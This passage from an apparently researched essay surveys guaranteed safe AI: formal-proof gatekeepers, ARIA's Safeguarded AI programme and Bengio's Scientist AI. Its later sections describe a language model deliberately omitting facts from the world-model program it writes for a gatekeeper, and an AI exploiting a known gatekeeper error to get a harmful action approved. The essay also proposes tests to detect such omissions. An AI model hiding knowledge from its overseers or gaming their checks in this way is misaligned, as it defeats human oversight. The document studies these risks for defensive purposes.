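Critics of the framework argue that a proof is about symbols, while most of the risk comes from the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain bugs, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. The AI threats that worry people most involve human bodies and minds, which are far harder to model than a lander. In 2022, a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. Predicting a new virus's effect on a person this way would require simulating trillions of cells for years, from a starting state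 that nobody can measure. Even a valid proof about the design of a DNA synthesiser doesn't establish that a physical machine matches the design.

Defenders reply that a model can be vague, as long as what really happens is always among the outcomes it allows. The car whose braking program was correct only on dry roads could instead assume that its stopping distance lies anywhere between speed²/16, for a dry road, and speed²/2, for ice. The guarantee would then cover ice, but with a gap of 40 metres the car could drive at no more than about 9 metres per second even on dry days, compared with 25 under the dry-road rule. For the virus, defenders suggest asking only whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. A synthesiser that refused all such sequences would also refuse some useful gene therapies.

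Critics doubt that models this cautious would let an AI do much. They also object that a system with a real guarantee wouldn't need a runtime monitor. That is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed" but a weak one to the design, because the proof only ever applied to the model. Defenders propose the approach for things like power grids, supply chains and software, and don't expect it to work for chatbots or where the outcome depends on what one particular person does. The two sides therefore disagree less about well-understood systems than the argument suggests, and most about anything that involves people.

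Another objection is that the gatekeeper's model would have to know about as much as the AI it checks, and that people can't build a readable model of that size by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this in part by noting that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Checking a plan can likewise be easier than choosing one, but only if the model's rules determine what counts as harm, which they don't when a plan works by persuading people. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They would let the model's people act in any of a broad set of ways, but then the verifier may be unable to prove that any plan involving people is safe.

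They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is plausible, but that model might exist only in the AI's weights.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to use that success to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

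In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the next phase of the programme's machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, because many of the skills it was meant to develop would soon be available anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections that control infrastructure such as power grids.

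The programme set out a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann, who now directs it, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. HACMS, a US defence research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

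ARIA attributes its shift to cybersecurity to the pace of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, rather than to a failed attempt to model the physical world. But cybersecurity avoids the hardest part of the original plan. People wrote the rules of software, so a model of a program can be nearly exact, like a model of a game in ARC-AGI-3. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it would be weak evidence that anyone can write a good enough model of a hospital.

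The programme plans to move on to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices before it ends in late 2027. Ammann expects that verification of scientific models, such as those of the climate or the economy, may have to test for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong. The thesis also points out that as AI takes over the search for proofs, safety depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

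### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, has proposed a different kind of gatekeeper. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. Because nobody can write a perfect specification, Scientist AI would block another AI's action if, under any plausible reading of the specification, the probability of a violation exceeded a set threshold.

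A 2025 conference paper listed by Mila, the Quebec AI institute, applies similar caution to theories about the world. It bounds the probability of harm by searching for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.1%, 0.2% and 40%. The weighted average is about 2%, so a gatekeeper that applies a 5% limit to the average would allow the action. A cautious gatekeeper that counts the third theory as plausible would apply the limit to its 40% and block the action. Neither gatekeeper can account for a theory that the system doesn't include.

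Scientist AI isn't a readable program, at least for now. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks both for the world model and for drawing conclusions from it. The readable part consists of sentences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design, in which a network estimates the probability that a statement is true. The network's training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

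The main result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, before training favours any of them. *C* is the factor by which training might increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. These numbers are invented, because Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* and *C* are small but don't measure them. The bound covers only harm that an ideal reasoner with the same data would foresee. It doesn't cover a hazard that the data show no sign of, just as a proof in the box program doesn't cover a ramp that the program lacks.

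The network can make its reasoning visible by outputting its reasons as sentences whose probabilities feed into the answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network might have beliefs that it can't express in words. They argue that using such beliefs to cause serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which training penalises.

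The full system doesn't exist yet. The 2026 paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that sorts claims from facts. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, describes the work as a foundation in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to it in September, according to LawZero (2026). In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* still described Scientist AI as being built.

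### What the author of the program leaves out

Code world models have a similar problem with hidden knowledge, even though every line is readable. A language model usually writes them, and it may leave out facts that its own predictions depend on. Suppose it writes the car's braking program from recordings made in summer. Its training data included a lot about ice, but a rule for dry roads passes every test, so the program leaves out temperature. Each variable in the program means what it should, but the effect of ice on braking is represented only in the language model's weights.

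Most omissions are probably innocent. A fact may make no difference to the recorded cases, or it may be too vague for code, like the ideas that OPINE-World keeps in notes. But a deliberate omission can produce exactly the same program as an innocent one. Two kinds of author correspond to the two reporters in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. One writes down what it expects to happen, while the other writes whatever fits the recordings and satisfies the reviewers. If a fact is absent from the recordings and the reviewers overlook it, the second author can leave it out and still pass. Selecting authors by their test results and approvals therefore doesn't favour the first.

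How much this matters depends on the design. If an ordinary search procedure plans inside the program, it can't use a fact that the program leaves out. The car may still crash on ice, but only because the program is wrong, and a value of ε that covers icy roads accounts for that error.

A gatekeeper is more likely to fail if the language model that wrote its program, or a similar one, also proposes the actions. Suppose the program wrongly approves one harmful action in a million. Someone choosing at random would almost never pick that action, but an AI that knows about the error can pick it on the first try. An error rate measured on ordinary actions doesn't limit the chance that such an AI gets a harmful action approved, so the program has to be right about every harmful action the AI could propose.

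### Testing for missing knowledge

One test for missing information is to have the language model forecast outcomes without access to its program, then compare both sets of forecasts with what happens. If the language model gives a car a 10% chance of stopping on ice, the program predicts a safe stop, and the car usually crashes, the language model left information it had out of the program. Researchers would have to compare the forecasts separately for each type of situation, because a gap that affects only a rare type hardly changes the overall average. They should also request forecasts of single outcomes, because the language model's small errors build up over long sequences and would hide what the program lacks.

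A gatekeeper could block any action on which the forecast and the program disagree, much as the car slows down when its network and program disagree. This would sacrifice some performance.

A language model that hides a fact could also give a forecast that matches its program, but its behaviour might still reveal the fact. In the flawed chess program, for example, capturing a minor piece on the last move is pointless because the game is a draw either way. If the language model regularly makes such captures when it plays without the program, it may well be relying on the rule missing from the program.

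Researchers could make the test much clearer by training a language model on a fact about an invented world, such as that a refuelling station works only once, and checking that the model uses the fact when it plays. They would then ask it to write a program from recordings in which nobody visits the station twice. They would reward short programs in some trials, and in others give the model a goal that it can reach only if the gatekeeper's program lacks the fact.

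If the language model omits the fact mainly in trials with such a goal, the omission is probably strategic. The researchers could then check whether the model's forecasts still reflect the fact. If the forecasts don't reflect it but the model's play still depends on it, comparing forecasts wouldn't protect a gatekeeper from an author that has a reason to hide something.
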